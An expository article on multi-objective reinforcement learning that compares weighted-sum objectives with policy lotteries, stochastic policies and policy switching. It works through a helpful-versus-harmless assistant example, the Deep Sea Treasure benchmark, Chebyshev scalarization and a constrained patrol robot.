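# Choosing at random among policies versus optimizing one weighted objective when alignment goals conflict

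## Two ways to serve several goals at once

In a multi-objective decision problem, an artificial intelligence agent acts over time and pursues several goals that can conflict. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants to generate electricity, supply farms with water and avoid floods, but cannot do as well as possible on all three at once. The usual method is to give each goal a fixed weight, add the weighted scores and optimize the total. A less common method is to prepare a separate policy for each goal and choose among them at random. The two methods can produce quite different behaviour from the same goals, and which does better depends on how one scores the result.

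Chat assistants built on language models are a current example. Their developers want them to be helpful and harmless, but these goals conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, add humor as a third goal and note that different users want different trade-offs. Researchers commonly handle the conflict with weights. In one experiment, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trains a language model to maximize *w* times a helpfulness reward plus (1 − *w*) times a harmlessness reward, and varies *w* to see which trade-offs result. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports a similar experiment on the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with five weights between 0.2 and 0.8.

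### Policies and their scores

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an agent's action in every situation, possibly at random. For the assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sorts policies by what they depend on. The most general kind may depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic stationary policy always takes the same action in the same state.

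An *objective* is one goal with a numerical score. A policy's *return* on an objective is its total score in one run, which here means one conversation. In problems that go on indefinitely, researchers usually multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that the total stays finite. Returns vary from run to run because users vary and because the policy itself may involve chance. The average of these returns is the *expected return*. With two objectives, a policy has two expected returns, which together form its expected-return vector.

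One policy dominates another when it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Dominance can't rank every pair of policies. For example, if two policies have expected returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), neither dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of expected-return vectors that no available policy dominates.

The simplest way to choose a point on the front is to maximize a *weighted sum*, which means multiplying each expected return by a fixed positive weight and adding the results, with the weights adding up to 1. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mining company whose policies yield different amounts of several minerals. If the company cares only about revenue, a weighted sum is exactly right, and the market prices are the weights. No comparable market sets a price for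 harmlessness in units of helpfulness, so somebody has to pick the weights for the assistant, and there may be no weights that express what that person wants.

A set is *convex* if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, for example, but a crescent is not. Three deterministic policies give three isolated points, which do not form a convex set, but mixing the policies fills in the space between them.

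### Three ways to mix

A *policy lottery* draws one policy at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The literature calls this a mixture policy. A *stochastic policy* is a single policy that chooses each action at random, with fixed probabilities in each state. *Policy switching* means alternating between policies within one run, and it need not be random.

An example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper by D. J. White shows the difference. There are one state and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that always takes the third action, the compromise, gets a return of (10, 10). A fair lottery between "always the first" and "always the second" has expected returns of (15, 15), as does a stochastic policy that chooses between those two actions by a fair coin toss at each step.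 An agent that alternates between them gets about (15.8, 14.2), with slightly more for whichever goal comes first. All three mixtures have higher expected returns on both goals than the compromise.

Single runs differ greatly between the methods, however. Under the lottery, every run ends at (30, 0) or (0, 30). Under step-by-step tossing, a run usually ends within a few points of (15, 15), and under alternation, every run ends at (15.8, 14.2).

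With more than one state, a further complication comes in: the probabilities of a stochastic policy are not the probabilities of the lottery it imitates. Take two policies that differ in a single state, and judge them by their average score per step over a very long run. Suppose the agent comes back to that state every 2 steps under the first policy and every 10 steps under the second. If it tosses a fair coin at each visit, it spends only a sixth of its time on the first policy's course, because each choice of the second commits it for five times as long. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give the correction. To match a lottery that draws the first policy with probability *b*, the agent should take the first policy's action with probability

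α = *b*ν₁ / (*b*ν₁ + (1 − *b*)ν₂),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time that the agent spends in the disputed state under each policy. With *b* = 1/2, ν₁ = 1/2 and ν₂ = 1/10, α comes to 5/6. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, derive a correction of the same form for discounted returns. They also prove that the expected-return vectors of stochastic stationary policies form a convex set when states and actions are finite. So as far as expected returns go, lotteries and stochastic policies reach the same places, provided one sets the step-by-step probabilities correctly.

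An agent that switches between policies can take account of how the run has gone so far, which a fixed schedule of coin tosses can't do. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives the example of a run that has earned (10, 0) on two objectives and ends with a choice between an action worth (0, 10) and one worth (5, 5). The first action gives the more balanced total, (10, 10) rather than (15, 5), but an agent that considered only future rewards would see the second as more balanced. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) presents two learning algorithms for policies that change course during a run, and reports substantial improvements over stationary deterministic policies.

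### Four policies for one assistant

Suppose the assistant's developers score helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 10 and can choose among three policies. Policy A answers every request in full, including dangerous ones, and has expected returns of (10, 0), with helpfulness listed first. Policy B refuses every request and scores (0, 10). Policy C compromises by hedging every answer, which makes it only partly useful, and it still reveals some dangerous material, so it scores (4, 4).

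If helpfulness has weight *w* and harmlessness has weight 1 − *w*, then A scores 10*w*, B scores 10(1 − *w*), and C scores 4 whatever the weight. The higher of A's and B's scores is always at least 5, so no weighting selects C. As *w* rises from 0 to 1, the choice switches from B to A at *w* = 0.5.

That would be a serious objection to weights if C were worth having. As long as the developers must commit to one of the three, C is on the Pareto front, since neither A nor B dominates it, and a person could sensibly want it. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in this position, who prefers a poorer site with both minerals to either of two richer sites that have only one each, because the poorer site partly satisfies clients with different interests. No fixed prices for the minerals would produce that preference. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) makes the same point with a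 one-step choice among several options, where optimizing weighted sums misses some of the Pareto-optimal ones.

A lottery between A and B, however, can beat C on both goals in expectation. A fair coin gives expected returns of ½(10, 0) + ½(0, 10) = (5, 5), compared with (4, 4) for C. Any lottery that draws A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also beats C on both goals.

Now replace C with policy D, a better compromise that answers ordinary questions well and refuses most dangerous ones, scoring (6, 6). D's weighted score is always 6. It beats A when 10*w* is below 6 and B when 10(1 − *w*) is below 6, so every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 selects D. D also beats the coin on each goal, 6 to 5. The scores at three sample weights are as follows.

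| Policy | Expected returns | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | (0, 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin, A or B | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C lies below the straight line between A and B, along which the two scores add up to 10, and D lies above it. Lotteries between A and B reach every point on that line, so at least one of them beats any compromise below it. Such a compromise is not optimal under any weights, whereas one above the line beats some of the lotteries and is optimal under some weights. Lotteries are still useful when D is available, but the ones worth considering change. Drawing A with probability 0.7 and B otherwise gives (7, 3), while drawing A with probability 0.25 and D otherwise gives (7, 4.5), which is better because the second score is higher and the first is the same.

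Whether real training produces compromises like C or like D is an empirical question, and evidence of tension between the goals does not settle it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines the models that grade an assistant's replies during training. In that study, graders trained on both goals did not consistently come close to graders trained on one. This result is consistent with either kind of compromise, because C and D both fall short of A on helpfulness and of B on harmlessness. Telling them apart requires knowing which side of the line the joint result is on.

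### Why a lottery cannot win under fixed weights

The table contains a pattern that holds in general. At every weight, the coin's score lies halfway between A's and B's. Let a lottery *L* draw policy π*ᵢ* with probability *pᵢ*, let V stand for the expected-return vector, and let **w** be the fixed weights. Then

**w** · V(*L*) = **w** · Σ *pᵢ*V(π*ᵢ*) = Σ *pᵢ* [**w** · V(π*ᵢ*)],

and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged, so **w** · V(*L*) ≤ maxᵢ **w** · V(π*ᵢ*).

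The two sides are equal only if every policy that the lottery might draw ties for best. In the example, this happens at *w* = 0.5 if D is not available, because A, B and every lottery between them score 5. At any other weight, either A or B scores higher than the coin flip.

The proof compares a lottery only with the policies it draws from, not with compromises such as C, which the coin beats at every weight. But a developer who judges by fixed weights and is considering the coin can always do at least as well by choosing A or B outright. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason why randomizing never helps with a single expected cost, then shows why it matters with several. In its example, the first move decides everything, and each of the two available moves puts the entire cost on a different objective. Tossing a coin between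 them splits the expected cost evenly. No deterministic policy can achieve that split, and no policy dominates it. Some weights make the even split tie for best, but none make it the only best option.

When a lottery over policies ties with one of the policies in it, practical considerations mostly favour using the single policy. Grand-Clément remarks that randomizing hands part of the decision to a random-number generator, and asks how one would explain that to practitioners, for example when treating patients.

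### What has to change for a lottery to win

The proof relies only on the score being linear in the expected returns, so a lottery can strictly win only when the score is nonlinear. There are respectable arguments that the score should be linear. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, derives a weighted sum from axioms about rational group choice. Still, people often judge nonlinearly. The simplest example is a minimum for each goal. If both goals must average at least 5, the coin passes while A, B and C all fail.

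Another case arises when fairness between the goals matters. Siddique and colleagues use the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts a policy's expected returns from lowest to highest and puts the largest weight on the lowest, so the weights apply to ranks rather than to particular goals. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, and so does B. A coin flip between A and B scores 5, which is higher than C's 4 but lower than D's 6. Siddique and colleagues prove that for concave scores like this one, some stochastic policy always does at least as well as the best deterministic policy.

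Randomizing among policies may also help under any other score that is not linear in expected returns. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* trains language models to maximize the expected reward of the best of four replies, a target that favors varied replies. Four attempts under policy A all score 0 on harmlessness. If each attempt instead starts with a fresh coin toss between A and B, at least one of the four comes from B with probability 15/16, so the highest harmlessness score averages about 9.4. By symmetry, the highest helpfulness score does too, although no single reply gets both. The experiment on real models agrees with this arithmetic. The new method did not outperform ordinary weighted training when the model gave a single reply, but it extended the Pareto front under best-of-four selection because its replies were more diverse.

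A nonlinear score favours mixing only if it rewards balance between the objectives. Someone who cares only about the better of the two expected returns, for example, scores A and B at 10 and the coin at 5, and so should not randomize. Luo and Pappas show that if the score improves whenever any objective does, an optimal policy is a mix of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, so two goals never require mixing more than two policies.

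Apart from best-of-four selection, all the scores so far judge policies *ex ante*, by their expected returns. One can also judge them *ex post*, by what happens in each run. Hayes and colleagues explain that the first approach averages the returns over many runs and scores the average, while the second scores each run and averages the scores. In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for late days with early ones, so the average matters, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey counts separately. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it reverses the fairness score's ranking of the coin and C. Judged ex ante, the coin earns 5 against C's 4. But suppose that A, B and C each deliver their expected returns in every conversation. Then each conversation under the coin ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), worth 2 either way, while each one under C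 is worth 4. The two-line proof applies to ex post scores of any shape, because a lottery's ex post score is an average of its members' ex post scores. This problem affects policy switching less, since an agent that alternates can serve both goals within a single run. Some objections to chance also rest on ex post judgments. Hayes and colleagues would rule out any reservoir policy with a chance of opening the dam gates and draining all the water, however good its other outcomes, because of the effect on the nearby town.

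## Deep Sea Treasure: a test problem where weights miss most of the good policies

Deep Sea Treasure is a small simulated task that researchers have used since 2011 to test multi-objective learning algorithms, and *SURFACE* (2026) still uses it. An agent steers a submarine and has two goals, to bring back valuable treasure and to spend little time. Ten policies are worth considering. Eight of them are like policy C, the assistant that hedged every answer, because no weighted sum ever selects them and some lottery beats each of them on average. A user could still have good reason to want one of the eight.

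### Ten treasures

*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes a submarine that starts in the top left corner of a grid ten squares wide and eleven deep, and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. Each step subtracts one point from the time objective. Reaching a treasure adds its value to the other objective and ends the trip. Nothing in the task is random. Cassimon and colleagues prove that colliding with an obstacle or running out of time never helps, so the good policies are the shortest routes to each of the ten treasures.

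Studies use different treasure values. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanazawa and Gupta, 2023) lists both the original values and a later set, the "convex version", shown in the last column below. The third column gives the average treasure from a lottery between the nearest and farthest treasures, with the probabilities set so that the average number of steps equals the number in that row.

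| Steps | Treasure (original) | Lottery with the same average time | Treasure (convex version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 | 16.1 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 | 19.6 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 | 20.3 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 | 22.4 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 | 23.7 |

None of the ten original policies dominates another, because a richer treasure always takes longer to reach. If treasure has weight *w* and time has weight 1 − *w*, a policy that fetches a treasure worth *T* in *n* steps scores *wT* − (1 − *w*)*n*. The nearest treasure scores 2*w* − 1 and the farthest 143*w* − 19, which are equal when *w* = 18/141, or about 0.128. The nearest treasure scores highest below that weight and the farthest above it. The other eight policies come closest to the top score at that weight, but they still lose.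 The nearest and farthest treasures both score −0.74 there, while the next best policy (2 in 3 steps) scores −2.36 and the policy that fetches 50 in 14 steps scores −5.83.

This happens because a fixed weighting treats every step as a loss of the same number of points. Going from the nearest treasure to the one worth 50 gains 49 points for 13 more steps, or about 3.8 points a step. Going from there to the farthest treasure gains 74 points for 5 more steps, or 14.8 a step. If the gain per step is enough for the agent to go as far as the 50-point treasure, it is also enough for the agent to continue to the farthest one, so the agent never stops at 50.

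Researchers call such a front non-convex or concave. The gap exists only among deterministic policies, since lotteries fill it in. *SURF* (2026) avoids the gap in a similar way, by optimizing how often the agent takes each action in each square, which makes the problem convex.

In the convex version, the gain per extra step never rises, falling from 3.75 points at the start to 0.65 at the end, so stopping early can make sense with a fixed penalty per step. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that weighted sums found eight of the ten policies on this version, and that a better choice of weights should find all ten. A lottery between the extremes is also less attractive here, because a fair coin flip between the nearest and farthest treasures averages 12.2 points in 10 steps, whereas one of the compromises collects 16.1 in 9. Both versions use the same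 map, so whether the compromises resemble policy C or policy D depends only on the treasure values.

### A coin between the extremes

With the original values, tossing a fair coin to choose between the nearest and farthest treasures gives an expected treasure of (1 + 124)/2 = 62.5 and an expected time of (1 + 19)/2 = 10 steps. This dominates the policy that fetches 50 in 14 steps. If the user can spare an average of 14 steps, choosing the farthest treasure with probability 13/18 and the nearest otherwise brings back 89.8 on average. As the table shows, each of the other seven middle policies also brings back less than a lottery with the same average time, often several times less.

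Roijers and colleagues credit this use of lotteries to 2009 work by Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev. Ordinary reinforcement learning on weighted sums first produces a few deterministic base policies, and the designer then sets the probabilities of a lottery among them to suit the user. Vamplew and colleagues found that the returns from these lotteries matched the user's preferences more closely than deterministic policies alone could. The method was also efficient because it needed only the policies that weighted sums can find, which in Deep Sea Treasure means learning two policies instead of ten.

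Roijers and colleagues warn that, among the policies that some weighting selects, only neighbours should be mixed. This matters in the convex version but not with the original values, which leave just two such policies. In the convex version, choosing the treasure worth 16.1 with probability 3/4 and the one worth 19.6 otherwise yields about 17 on average, in an average of 10 steps. Mixing the two extreme policies yields 12.2 in the same average time.

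### Averages or single trips

Under the coin, half the trips bring back 1 after a single step and the other half bring back 124 after 19 steps, so no trip brings back the average of 62.5. Suppose a user needs at least 50 within 14 steps on each trip, perhaps because a buyer leaves port then. The coin fails this user every time, because the nearest treasure is worth too little and the farthest takes too long. Of the ten deterministic policies, only the one that fetches 50 in 14 steps meets the requirement, even though the coin dominates it in expectation.

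Researchers have two criteria for such cases, which correspond to judging ex ante and ex post. Let **R** be the vector of returns from one run, let *u* be a utility function that turns such a vector into a single score, and let E stand for the average over runs. Cassimon and colleagues give the definitions:

- utility of the expected return, or *scalarized expected return* (SER): *u*(E[**R**])
- expected utility of the return, or *expected scalarized return* (ESR): E[*u*(**R**)]

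Let the user's utility be the value of the treasure if the trip meets the requirement, and zero otherwise. Under the first criterion, the coin's average treasure of 62.5 and average trip of 10 steps meet the requirement, so it scores 62.5 and beats the middle policy's 50. Under the second, both of the coin's possible trips score zero, so the coin does too, while the middle policy still scores 50. The task itself has no randomness, so the two criteria can give different scores only to policies that use chance.

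The second criterion does not always favour the middle policy. If a user values each trip at its treasure minus 5 points per step, the middle policy scores −20 and the coin flip averages 12.5. Always going for the farthest treasure beats both, with a score of 29.

Cassimon and colleagues use traffic lights as an example of the first criterion, because a signal policy runs repeatedly. Their example of the second is an automated search for a neural network design, which someone runs only once.

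The best reason to care about averages is that there will be many trips, but an operator who sends out many trips does not need a lottery. Sending the submarine to the nearest treasure on odd-numbered trips and the farthest on even-numbered ones also averages 62.5 in 10 steps, and the average is exact after every second trip. With a coin, the average treasure over 100 trips would typically miss 62.5 by about 6 points. Chance is more useful where nobody can coordinate the runs, such as when many copies of an agent work separately and keep no common record.

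### Why some users want deterministic policies

Users may also reject randomness for reasons that have little to do with either criterion. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) cite safety, accountability and interpretability, and regard deterministic treatment protocols as essential in medicine. Roijers and colleagues suggest that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be unethical. Kanazawa and Gupta argue that stochastic policies are unpredictable, which complicates quality assurance.

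Some of these reasons count less than others against a policy lottery. The quality-assurance objection is strongest against a policy that tosses a coin at every step, which can produce an enormous number of different runs. A lottery between two deterministic policies produces only two kinds of trip here, and an engineer can test both. The accountability objection is harder to answer, as Grand-Clément's question about treating patients suggests.

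### Reaching the missed policies without chance

A user who wants the treasure worth 50 in 14 steps can ask for it most simply with a *threshold*. The user sets a limit on one objective and maximizes the other, for example by asking for the most valuable treasure within 14 steps. Moving the limit from 1 step to 19 picks out each of the ten policies. *gTLO* (2022) trains a neural network to do this for many thresholds at once. It recovered nearly every policy on the original treasure values, while the same kind of network trained on weighted sums converged to the two extreme policies.

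Another option is to keep the weights but stop adding. *Chebyshev scalarization* measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point **z**, which combines the best achievable value on each objective, and counts only the largest weighted shortfall. The best policy is the one that minimizes

max*ₒ* *wₒ* |V*ₒ*(π) − *zₒ*|,

where V*ₒ*(π) is the policy's expected return on objective *o*. In Deep Sea Treasure, the ideal is a treasure of 124 in 1 step. The worst shortfalls among the ten policies are 123 points of treasure and 18 steps, so weights of 1/123 and 1/18 put the two goals on a common scale. The policy that fetches 50 in 14 steps then has shortfalls of 74/123 = 0.60 and 13/18 = 0.72, and its score is the larger, 0.72. Both extremes score 1, since each is as bad as possible on one goal. The closest rival, 24 in 13 steps, scores 0.81. So these weights select exactly the policy that no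 weighted sum can.

Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Perny and Weng that every Pareto-optimal policy is best under some Chebyshev weights if we add a very small weighted sum to break ties.

However, Chebyshev scalarization does not by itself rule out lotteries. The coin's expected returns have shortfalls of 61.5/123 and 9/18, both 0.5, so the coin beats every deterministic policy when the method is applied to averages. If each trip is scored separately, the coin gets 1, the worst possible score, every time. The user still has to decide whether to score average returns or individual trips, or else exclude random policies.

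Röpke and colleagues use a Chebyshev function inside a search for the whole front. Their method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, asks a series of questions of the same form: is there a policy that beats this reference point on every objective? To answer, a learning algorithm maximizes

min*ⱼ* λ*ⱼ*(*vⱼ* − *rⱼ*) + ρ Σ*ⱼ* λ*ⱼ*(*vⱼ* − *rⱼ*),

where **v** is the policy's expected-return vector, **r** is the reference point, the λs put the objectives on a common scale, and ρ sets the strength of the tie-breaking sum. Here the score rewards a policy for clearing a minimum by a wide margin, where the earlier formula penalized it for missing an ideal.

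On Deep Sea Treasure, a simplified version of the search would first maximize each goal alone to find the two extremes. It would then look for a policy that fetches more than 1 in fewer than 19 steps. With ρ near zero, it would choose 50 in 14 steps, because the smaller of that policy's two margins, 5/18 of the range, is larger than the smaller margin of any other policy. No policy beats this one on both goals, and anything worse on both is useless, so only two regions remain to search: treasures between 1 and 50 in fewer than 14 steps, and treasures above 50 in fewer than 19. Searching them finds 16 in 9 steps and 74 in 17. Each new policy splits its region in the same way, and the search discards any region it finds empty.

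Röpke and colleagues prove that the search ends, and that every Pareto-optimal policy is then within a chosen tolerance of one it has found. With a tolerance of 1 on both objectives, the search takes at most 123 + 18 − 1 = 140 questions for these ranges. This bound grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The proof assumes that every question is answered correctly, but answering even one is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, the method uses ordinary reinforcement learning to answer the questions and backtracks when a later result reveals a mistake.

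### What learning algorithms find

A scoring rule that selects the right policy in principle is of little use if an agent can't learn from it. Most reinforcement learning calculates the value of a whole run by adding up the values of its steps, which works for weighted sums but not for Chebyshev scores. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), with an ideal of (3, 3) and equal weights. The whole run reaches the ideal and gets a perfect score of 0, but the scores of the two separate steps add up to −3.03. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) explains that, for this reason, a Chebyshev learner isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy, although it can still find good ones.

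Van Moffaert and Nowé propose Pareto Q-learning as an alternative. For every action in every state, the algorithm stores a set of possible return vectors and throws out the dominated ones, so it doesn't need weights.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared weighted sums, Chebyshev scalarization and Pareto Q-learning on the original treasure values, with 11 weightings for each of the two scalarized methods and ten repetitions. Pareto Q-learning found 9 policies, while weighted sums ended with only the two extremes. Chebyshev scalarization ended with 3, and its third policy usually reached the treasure worth 3 in 5 steps, which was not a more useful compromise. Both scalarized methods found other good policies during training but lost them.

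Shah and Jeewa count ten policies on the true front and conclude that Pareto Q-learning missed one, the policy that reaches the treasure worth 24. But their experiment multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. With that discount, the treasure of 24, reached at the thirteenth step, is worth 6.78, while the treasure of 16, reached at the ninth, is worth 6.89. The missed policy is therefore dominated, since it takes longer and earns less, and Pareto Q-learning found the whole front.

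The experiment also shows that *hypervolume*, a common measure, can easily hide the problem. Hypervolume is the area that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed poor reference point. The two extreme policies alone scored 777.66, compared with 801.84 for the full front, so a method that missed most of the policies still got 97 percent of the maximum.

Neither alternative beat weighted sums on every task. On a second task, in which an agent collects three kinds of object in a four-room building, Chebyshev scalarization found fewer policies than weighted sums did, and Pareto Q-learning could not run because its tables would have grown too large. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* (d'Almeida and Mossé) addresses a different limit of such tables by extending them to tasks that never end.

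Neural networks can find these policies without tables. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trains a network that takes the desired return as an input, so a user can in effect request a treasure worth 50 in 14 steps. The network recovered all ten policies. In 2025 experiments by Röpke and colleagues, this network and two of the three versions of their own method found the complete Deep Sea Treasure front in all five repetitions, and the third version came close. Two leading weighted-sum methods left much larger gaps, even though the experiment let them keep every good policy they found during training. Röpke and colleagues' method tended to need more training than the conditioned network because it learns one policy at a time, but it does not require a deterministic environment.

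Because Deep Sea Treasure has no randomness, these results on deterministic policies hold under both criteria. In a random environment, the two criteria can favor different policies, and learning to maximize the utility of the expected return becomes hard. Suppose a current carries the submarine to one of two areas at random, and the user cares about average treasure and average time. The best choice in one area depends on what the agent would have done in the other, because a long trip in one can make up for a short trip in the other. An agent that considers only the trip it is on lacks that information. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) showed with a small example that learners which work from estimated values may be unable to find the best policy under random transitions. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues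 (2025) followed this up with experiments on such learners in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*.

One version of Röpke and colleagues' method has the same difficulty. It should choose actions using the average reward so far across all runs, but it can only use the reward so far in the current run. That version did worst of their three on Minecart, a mining task with random outcomes. Minecart's front is convex by design, and the weighted-sum methods came closest to it.

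Expected utility of the return is easier in this respect, because each trip gets its own score and the agent can remember what it has earned so far. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) applies this idea to Deep Sea Treasure with the concave front. It gives the network the accumulated reward as an input, trains under many Chebyshev weights, and archives the good policies it finds so later training cannot lose them.

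## A patrol robot whose task no fixed weights can produce

In Deep Sea Treasure, fixed weights missed most of the good deterministic policies, but lotteries filled the gaps between the ones they found. Fixed weights can still fail when an agent may use chance. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a patrol task that a robot can do by tossing coins, but that no fixed weights single out.

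The robot moves among a base and two regions that it has to monitor. From the base, it must go to region 1 or region 2 at the next step. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. Its owner wants it to spend at least a third of its steps in each region over the long run, and otherwise as many as possible at the base. This is a *constrained problem*, in which an agent maximizes one objective while the others must reach set levels. The limits leave at most a third of the steps for the base, so the best possible result is a third in each of the three places.

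### Every setting of the weights

The task becomes a weighted sum if the robot earns 1 point for each step at the base, λ₁ points for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. The λs are the *multipliers* of the two constraints. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the base's weight can stay at 1.

The robot has to leave the base after every visit, so it can spend at most half its time there. If it shuttles between the base and region 1, it earns (1 + λ₁)/2 points per step on average, and if it stays in region 1, it earns λ₁. Shuttling is therefore better when λ₁ is below 1, and staying is better when it is above 1. The table covers every case except those that only swap the two regions.

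| Weights | Best policies | Shares of time (base, region 1, region 2) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Shuttle between the base and region 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | No time in region 2 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to the base after every visit to a region | (1/2, *x*, 1/2 − *x*) | The regions get half the time between them and need two thirds |
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ < 1 | Anything that avoids region 2 | (*x*, 1 − *x*, 0) | No time in region 2 |
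| λ₁ > 1, λ₂ < λ₁ | Stay in region 1 | (0, 1, 0) | No time in region 2 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Stay in either region | (0, *x*, 1 − *x*) | No time at the base |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | Every policy | Anything possible | The weights express no preference |

At the last setting, every step earns one point wherever the robot is. The right policy is then optimal, but so is staying in region 1 forever, and the reward gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

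Equal weights are nevertheless the correct multipliers according to the standard theory of constrained optimization. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the robot earns 1 point per step, and subtracting the two required shares leaves 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, the largest share of time the base can have within the limits. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a theorem that the best multipliers always give the right value. But the value alone doesn't specify how the robot should move to achieve it.

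Ties like this one should be common. Under any fixed weights, at least one deterministic policy is optimal, but constrained problems often require a stochastic policy. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, the stochastic policy can be optimal under the same weights only if it ties with the deterministic one.

### Coins, cycles and lotteries

Under the simplest stochastic policy that works, the robot tosses a fair coin at every step. At the base, the toss determines which region it visits, and in a region, whether it stays or returns. In the long run, the robot spends a third of its time in each place, but over 1,000 steps, the share of time in a region typically differs from one third by about 2 percentage points.

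A robot with some memory doesn't need to choose at random. It can go to the base, spend two steps in region 1, return to the base, spend two steps in region 2, and repeat. It then spends exactly two steps of every six-step cycle in each place.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a more general form of policy switching, in which the weights, called multipliers, change during the run. The robot first learns the best policy for every setting of the multipliers. On patrol, it raises a region's multiplier when the region has recently had less than its required share of time and lowers it when the region has had more. The multiplier records the shortfall so far, and the robot changes policy when the shortfall grows large enough. Each policy it follows fails on its own, as the table shows, but switching among them meets the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard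 assumptions, this method meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1 and brings the main objective close to its best possible value. They also simulated a larger patrol with four regions, which required 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the robot's time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

A policy lottery can produce the same shares on average. With probability 2/3, draw a policy that maximizes time at the base: it returns after every visit and picks the next region by a coin toss, so its shares are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). With probability 1/6 each, draw a policy that stays in region 1 or one that stays in region 2. The expected shares are

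2/3 · (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) + 1/6 · (0, 1, 0) + 1/6 · (0, 0, 1) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Yet every run breaks the limits. Four runs in six give each region only a quarter of the time, and the other two leave out a region entirely. The lottery is a solution if the limits apply to expected shares, as they usually do in constrained problems, but it does not help an owner who wants each patrol to cover both regions.

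The lottery's proportions would suit a fleet of six robots, with four that keep returning to the base and one that stays in each region. But as with repeated submarine trips, an operator who controls all six doesn't need to draw lots.

### Frequencies mix, but action probabilities do not

The fair coin and the lottery have the same expected shares, and a general result explains why a stochastic policy can always match a lottery this way. A *state-action frequency* is the share of time the agent spends in a given state taking a given action. The patrol has six of these frequencies, one for each permitted move. They can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the robot must enter each place as often as it leaves. For example, it must go from the base to region 1 as often as it returns.

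All these conditions are linear, so if two lists of frequencies satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does as well. The possible lists therefore form a convex set, specifically a *polytope*, which has flat faces and finitely many corners. Each corner gives the frequencies of a deterministic policy. An agent's expected return on an objective is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. This is also linear, so the possible expected returns form a polytope too.

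To turn frequencies back into a stochastic policy, divide each one by the total for its state:

π(*a* | *s*) = μ(*s*, *a*) / Σ*ₐ′* μ(*s*, *a′*),

where μ(*s*, *a*) is the frequency of action *a* in state *s*, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability of choosing *a* there. Under the lottery, the robot spends 1/3 of its time in region 1 on average. Half of this, 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, comes from the policy that always leaves the region. The other half, 1/6 × 1, comes from the policy that always stays. The probability of staying is therefore (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2, the same as with the fair coin.

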